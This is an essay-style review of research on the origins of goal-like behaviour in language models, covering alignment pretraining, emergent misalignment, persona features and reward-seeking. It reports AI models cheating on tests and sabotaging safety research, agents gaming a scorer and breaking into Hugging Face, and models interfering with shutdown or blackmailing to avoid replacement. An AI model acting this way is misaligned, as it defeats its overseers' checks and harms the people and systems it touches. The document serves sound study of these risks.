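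Supporters can add that fluent text triggers people's mindreading even when there is no mind behind it. This explains why our impressions of a model are unreliable, but it does not account for a model taking a series of effective steps towards some result.

People who think of the model as an operating system agree with the first view that the model has no goals. They disagree only in thinking that the Assistant has some. This difference matters most when developers connect a model to tools that let it send messages or spend money, because a simulated character's plan, whatever we call it, can then have real effects.

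### Does pretraining resemble evolution, learning or culture?

To apply Heyes's theory to models, we would need to know which of her three sources of information pretraining corresponds to. Pretraining resembles each of them in some way.

Pretraining resembles genetic evolution in that it happens before anyone uses the model and gives every copy the same starting point for later learning. But it involves no population of competing organisms, and its information comes from human writing rather than from survival. The network's design and training procedure are a closer match for the genome.

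Pretraining resembles individual learning in that a single system corrects its own errors, somewhat as the Rescorla–Wagner rule describes. But a child learns by acting and seeing what happens, whereas the model only predicts existing text.

Training a model on human culture resembles cultural inheritance in that nearly all the information comes from earlier people, but it lacks the social interaction that Heyes's definition of culture requires.

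Marks and colleagues call this training "quite unlike biological evolution or human learning". Byrnes gives a reason in *Ruthless sociopath ASI*. When a person predicts what someone will say, she predicts sounds. To say the same thing herself, she has to send commands to her larynx, and there is no simple way to translate the sounds into those commands. But a language model's predicted next word can serve directly as its output.

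This is the correspondence problem again, the puzzle of how people turn a movement they see into one they make. A language model never faces this problem, which Heyes thinks children need years of social experience to solve. The connection with Heyes is an inference, but it suggests copying is much easier for a model than for a child. A child also needs some motive to copy. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that reward learning entirely determines competent behaviour in brains, while imitation largely determines it in language models.

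Colas and colleagues propose agents that set their own goals. Designers would give these agents built-in motives, such as a reward for improving their knowledge or mastering a skill, and the agents would learn from language and from people which goals are worth having. Such agents would fit Heyes's account of humans, a starter kit plus culture, better than models pretrained on text do, although the proposal draws on Vygotsky's psychology.

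### How genes could shape values

The comparison also depends on how people get their own values. Alex Turner, who worked on the theorems about keeping options open, argued in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes can specify few of them directly. His argument runs as follows:

1. To make people fear death by a direct route, genes would have to build a circuit that responds when a person thinks about death.
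2. People learn the concept of death, and the brain cells that represent it need not be in the same place in everyone.
3. Genes are fixed before this learning starts, so they cannot specify where the circuit should connect.
4. Genes can connect circuits to the senses, whose wiring is predictable. They could, for example, make the sight of a cute face rewarding.
5. Most complex values must therefore develop from simpler inherited rewards and general learning.

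AI developers face the same difficulty. They might want a model to value trees, but before training they cannot know which of its connections will come to represent a tree. Turner considered whether concepts might always form in the same relative positions. He objected that people born blind develop a very different layout but still care about others. His estimate of the chance that genes nevertheless reach several such concepts has varied between 3% and 8%.

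Readers suggested two ways around the problem. Genes could rely on a rough substitute for the concept, as when a newly hatched chick follows any large moving thing nearby, which is usually its parent, and learns to recognise the parent from there. Genes could also build on bodily states. Fear involves old circuits that control the heart and hormones, and a brain that learns to predict these states will connect them with dangerous people without any gene for the concept of danger. Turner replied that the chick relies on things its senses detect directly. He agreed that he should have discussed the older circuits, but asked for evidence that they give genes access to abstract ideas.

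His second premise is also open to question. Evolutionary psychologists who believe in inherited mechanisms for dealing with cheating or kinship do not accept that people learn all the relevant concepts. If genes build the mechanism, they can also influence what it connects to. The argument therefore works best against theories that combine learned concepts with inherited desires about them.

Byrnes agrees that genes work through rewards but puts more weight on what those rewards are. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he describes an inherited reward function with dozens of innate drives. He considers social instincts critical to growing up kind and notes that some sociopaths come from loving families. These cases show that a good home is not always enough, but what those sociopaths lack could be general fearfulness or attention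 to faces rather than a dedicated social instinct.

One commenter on *The heritability of human values*, a critique of Turner's approach, guesses that describing the inherited rewards would take thousands of lines of computer code, and describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. Turner and Byrnes could both accept this, but they differ over what it implies for AI. Turner treats people as evidence of how simple rewards can grow into complex values. His collaborator Quintin Pope, in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, writes that this process does not rely on principles very different from those of current AI. Byrnes thinks the particular social rewards matter, and that language models behave decently because they imitate people who have these rewards, rather than because they have the rewards themselves.

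If Byrnes is right, a model can acquire the outward signs of a drive without having the drive itself. Marks and colleagues report that when someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". It had learned from text written by people with bodies, and it reproduced their point of view.

### What the four views predict

The views lead to different predictions about what happens to a goal-like behaviour when its surroundings change. The predictions below are partly inferences, because none of the sources sets out the whole comparison. Marks and colleagues discuss the effects of text and framing, and Byrnes discusses those of reward.

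| Source of the behaviour | If the training text changes | If the reward changes | If the assigned character changes | If the behaviour stops being useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters learned from text | It follows the new portrayals | It changes if the rewarded answers suggest a different sort of character | It changes to suit the new character | It continues if it suits the character |
| Rewarded tendencies | It changes little | It changes after enough training | It carries over to the new character in similar situations | It continues like a habit until further training weakens it |
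| Generally useful goals | It changes little if the model can still plan | It survives many different rewards | It continues if the new character also has something to achieve | It stops once the model detects that it no longer helps |
| No goals of its own | It follows the new text | Some outputs become more common | It changes to suit the request | It continues if such text usually goes that way |

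The last column separates instrumental goals from the rest. Marks and colleagues give an example of a useless behaviour in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon and then reasoned worse. They suggest the model was predicting how a person in that position would feel. A habit left over from training could also survive without being useful, but it is hard to see why training would have rewarded panic.

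The first and fourth rows are nearly the same, so these tests cannot easily distinguish a character's goals from mere patterns in text. A better test would put the model in a situation that no text describes. A model playing a character with a goal should find new ways to pursue it, while a model relying only on familiar patterns should stop pursuing it consistently.

Changing the reward is a weak test of which view is right, because training that strengthens a habit also provides evidence about the Assistant's character. Researchers can learn more from how the model's other behavior changes. If a model learns to write insecure code and then does so in other programs, either view can explain it. If it also becomes hostile to people in conversations unrelated to code, a malicious character explains this better than a habit of writing bad code.

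## Evidence on the origins of models' goal-like behaviour

Researchers can change what a language model learns from and observe how its behaviour changes, which they can rarely do with a child. In recent experiments, they have altered the text that models read about AI, trained models on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, and changed what models were rewarded for. The results count against the simplest versions of several of the four views of where a model's goals come from, although nobody designed the experiments to compare those views.

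### Changing how the training text portrays AI

Many stories and essays on the web describe AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on them might learn to predict that an AI will act this way, and then act this way itself. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what developers and users want.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The models had the same design and about 550 billion tokens of training text each, but the text about AI differed. The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most of the documents that mentioned AI removed. They trained others on ordinary text plus synthetic articles, research papers and stories in which an AI faced a tempting choice and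 behaved either badly or well.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with an acceptable action and a harmful one. The harmful action would serve many goals, for instance by letting the AI avoid shutdown or gain resources. The table shows how often models chose the harmful action in the 2,671 scenarios that the synthetic documents covered. All the models went through the same post-training.

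| What the model read about AI | Harmful choices before post-training | Harmful choices after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Very little | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs, throughout pretraining | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| The same kind of documents, only at the end | 73.5% | 47.5% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs, throughout pretraining | 9.2% | 12.4% |
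| The same kind of documents, only at the end | 0.9% | 14.4% |

Most of the benefit of reading about well-behaved AIs throughout pretraining survived post-training. Compared with ordinary text, these documents lowered the rate of harmful choices by 35.5 percentage points before post-training and by 28.6 points after it, so the share that survived was

28.6 ÷ 35.5 ≈ 81%

The share falls to 61% when the prompt doesn't tell the model it is an AI assistant. A smaller share of the harm survived post-training. Documents about badly behaved AIs at the end of pretraining raised the rate by 28.8 points, of which only 6.5 points, or 23%, remained.

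A model given text about badly behaved AIs throughout pretraining ended up making fewer harmful choices than a model given ordinary text. This is hard to explain if models simply copy the portrayals in their training data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

In 1,503 scenarios with no matching documents, training on text about well-behaved AIs reduced harmful choices from 40% to 6% before post-training, so the models had not just memorised answers. But the effect was fairly specific. Stories with a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, helped much less than documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, and scores on a test of general personality traits hardly changed. The tendency was strongest where the training text had been most relevant. Heyes looks for signature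 limits of this kind in imitation, and they make it reasonable to call the tendency a gadget-like disposition.

The effect also persisted after further training on coding and multiple-choice questions. The later version of *Alignment Pretraining* found no sign that such training made models revert towards their previous behaviour, although an earlier abstract had reported that it did.

Tice and colleagues compared similar learners that had received different cultural input, as in the comparison of Nicaraguan signers, but their models did not also differ in age and upbringing. However, they tested which action a model would choose, not whether it could reason about beliefs, so the documents may have changed only what Heyes calls the grist. They also trained only one model of each kind, and a model's choice between two written options may reflect what it expects an AI to do more than what it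 would do with real tools.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a harder test. The researchers started with a model that had completed ordinary pretraining and was similar in size to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs, another on 230,000 about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither. All three then received reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems, with no safety training.

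The copies still differed in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own scenarios, though by less. In more realistic tests, the difference mostly disappeared. The three copies had similar average scores when they worked as agents, carrying out tasks in several steps. In conversations, the copies trained on either kind of document tended to behave better than the copy trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made the subject of alignment more prominent for the model, however the AIs in them behaved.

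How much of the effect survives therefore depends on the post-training and on how researchers measure it. There is good evidence that text shapes a model's expectations about AI, but much weaker evidence that these expectations control what a capable agent does. The results also can't distinguish the view that goals belong to learned characters from the view that models have no goals, because both predict that output will follow the text.

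### Training on a narrow task

The previous section argued that if a model trained to write insecure code also became hostile in unrelated conversations, a malicious character would explain this better than a habit. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported this result in February 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026).

Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. For GPT-4.1, a more capable model, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

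Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when users had asked for it, for example for educational purposes. Betley and colleagues infer that the effect depends on the intention the training examples suggest. This fits the view that models learn characters from text. If the models had only learned a habit of writing bad code, both sets of insecure code should have had the same effect.

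Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal. Their result is therefore better evidence that narrow training can produce a general character than that the model was pursuing a plan.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for this character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, which researchers then try to interpret. They chose the features that had become more active after training on bad advice, and strengthened or weakened each one. Ten had especially strong effects. Strengthening one of these, which they named the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the models trained on bad advice.

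The autoencoder had learned its features from the model's activity on pretraining text. The toxic persona feature therefore corresponds to something in ordinary writing, as we would expect if training on bad advice had selected an existing character. But the name "toxic persona" is the researchers' interpretation, and several other features also contributed. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues identified patterns of activity, which they called persona vectors, for traits such as malice and flattery, and used them to adjust how strongly a model displayed each trait.

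Wang and colleagues also found emergent misalignment when they rewarded OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for bad advice. In a version without safety training, the model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona. A reward is a single number, so it carries far less information than a page of example text. Wang and colleagues argue that such limited information could produce a whole pattern of behaviour more easily if the model already represented that pattern.

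The change can also be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues found that training on 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment they measured in a model trained on insecure code. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can hide the problem until something in the context triggers it, so normal answers on a standard test do not prove that the malicious character is gone.

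### Other explanations for the broad spread

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that narrow training erodes a model's earlier safety training. If so, harmful answers would reappear because the training that suppressed them had eroded, and the model need not have adopted a new character. Erosion may contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found the same effect in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and Betley and colleagues found it in a model that had only been pretrained.

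Another explanation is that training favours becoming harmful in general over becoming harmful only in the narrow task. According to Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a blog post about research on this question, the broad change fits the training examples better and is more stable. This explanation is compatible with the idea of a learned character, because a malicious character could be what makes the broad change so easy to learn.

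A third possibility is that the spread does not depend on the meaning of the training data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment with a GPT-4.1 model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. The researchers had it produce sequences of numbers, then removed any that contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned, even though nothing in them would suggest a villain to a human reader. Because the first model was already misaligned, the experiment shows how misalignment can pass between models, but not where it comes from.

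Tice and colleagues tested whether training a model on text about well-behaved AIs would protect it from emergent misalignment. They then trained their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All the models became misaligned, whatever text about AI they had been trained on earlier. This is evidence against the view that emergent misalignment comes mainly from stories about evil machines, since it also appeared in the model trained on very few of them. It is weaker evidence against the broader idea that models learn characters from human writing, because removing text about AI still leaves plenty of malicious people in the training data.

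### Changing what earns reward

Developers can accidentally reward a model for cheating, for example when its program passes the tests without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious people and reasoned about harmful goals. When the training instructions presented the cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but did not become misaligned more broadly. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises these findings.

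The second result is especially informative because the new instructions changed what the cheating appeared to mean, while the cheating and the reward stayed the same. If reward only strengthened the behaviour it followed, the instructions should have made little difference, but they should matter if the model is also learning what sort of character would cheat.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3, Meta's downloadable 70-billion-parameter model. They trained it five times under each condition on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would fail. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned in other situations, including a test in which a model had a chance to frame a human colleague for breaking the law. With the reframed instructions, models that cheated scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. However,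 Jose and Stastny cite a replication by Satvik Golechha and colleagues in which reframing made no measurable difference.

The researchers also tried to give the model a reassuring view of reward hacking before the reward training. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model seemed to adopt this view, speaking well of reward hacking and defending it in debates. Yet once it learned to reward hack, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents.

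The misalignment scores in its four training runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. All four scores were thus higher than all five of the others. There are 126 ways to choose four runs out of nine, so if the documents made no difference, the probability of this exact split would be

1 ÷ 126 ≈ 0.008

A chance result is therefore unlikely, although the experiment used only one model.

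Jose and Stastny think that documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an old one. In another experiment, they used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical opinions, and models that later learned to cheat expressed those opinions. But the link between cheating and bad character appears throughout a vast amount of human writing, and 56,000 documents did not break it. These results support the view that text shapes a model's character, but count against the simpler view that developers can revise that character by adding text. They also show that what a model says about its values can be a poor guide to how later training will change it.

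Good behaviour may spread in a similar way. OpenAI reports that when a small fraction of a model's reinforcement learning examples rewarded beneficial traits, the model's behaviour also improved outside those examples. This could be because the model learned a character, or because training rewarded a tendency that is useful in many situations.

### Whether models learn to seek reward

Reward might also teach a model to please whatever is grading it. OpenAI tested this by training two copies of a model on contradictory fictional documents. One copy read that automatic graders favour a compact way of writing loops in code, called a list comprehension, while European law requires ordinary loops. The other copy read the reverse. The researchers then measured

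grader gap = rate of list comprehensions when the grader favours them − rate when the law favours them

Suppose the first copy used list comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%. The gap would be 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model with a fixed habit of using list comprehensions would have a gap of zero, because what it had read about graders and laws would make no difference.

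When OpenAI applied the test to versions of its o3 model from successive stages of reinforcement learning, the later versions sided with the grader more. This is good evidence that reward can produce something broader than a habit. Like an innate drive, it can attach to almost any behaviour, but it developed during training. It also depends on text, because the model had to learn from documents what the grader would reward.

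A tendency of this kind may have contributed to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI for six days and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents' main motive seems to have been to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents spent days trying to get the scorer to accept solutions that were not genuine.

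The incident fits the view that models have learned to satisfy automatic checks by any available means. But knowing how a scorer works would also help an agent pursue almost any goal that depended on its score, including one a user had assigned. A character who would do anything to win might also behave this way. Noze adds that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, which is another reason to be cautious about inferring motives from what the agents wrote. Because nobody varied the agents' training or instructions, the incident alone cannot show which explanation is right.

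### Apparent self-preservation

In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some models interfered with a shutdown that would have stopped them from finishing a task. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found that this behaviour largely disappeared when the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority. A strong drive for self-preservation should not disappear so easily. The finding fits a model that misjudged which instruction mattered more and resisted shutdown in order to finish the task it had been given.

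An instrumental goal can still cause harm when instructions are unclear, and other evidence suggests that training text also contributes to such behaviour. Many of the scenarios in Tice and colleagues' study involved self-preservation, and training on documents about well-behaved AIs greatly reduced harmful choices overall. OpenAI's later study included a scenario in which a model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. The copy trained on documents about well-behaved AIs did best, followed by the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs, and then the copy trained on neither. If models simply imitated the AIs described in their training text, the documents about badly behaved AIs should have made blackmail more common.

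### One behaviour with two possible motives

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) designed a behaviour that two motives could explain equally well. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained one version of a model on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter, a set of rules for sharing out the work fairly, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew. They then trained both versions on the same 8,192 examples, in which the fair choice was always also the cheapest.

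During this training, both versions had the same correct answers to learn, so answering correctly would not have shown which motive a model had acquired. Baines and colleagues then tested them on voyages where the charter and profit favoured different crews. The version that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the version that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical later training can adopt different values because of what they read beforehand.

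This influence was easy to override. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases in which the dispatcher broke the charter to save money. Even the model trained on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter then followed it only 13% of the time. It also began to follow the charter less often when doing so cost more. In conversation, however, it still stated the charter's rules correctly and endorsed them about as often as before.

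The training method also mattered. In another model, Baines and colleagues replaced the worked examples with reinforcement learning, again using only voyages for which both motives favoured the same crew. With worked examples, reading about the charter had made the model follow it 34 percentage points more often. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning before the answer, the increase was only 8 points. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but then chose the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

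Most of these experiments had only one run per condition, and choosing crews is much simpler than the work people give to AI agents. The results still show that a model's behaviour can have more than one origin. Text can supply a motive that decides what a model does when its later training leaves the matter open, while examples or rewards determine whether the model keeps acting on that motive. To identify the origins of a real model's behaviour, researchers would need to vary the text and the reward separately, then test the model in situations where the possible motives lead to different actions.
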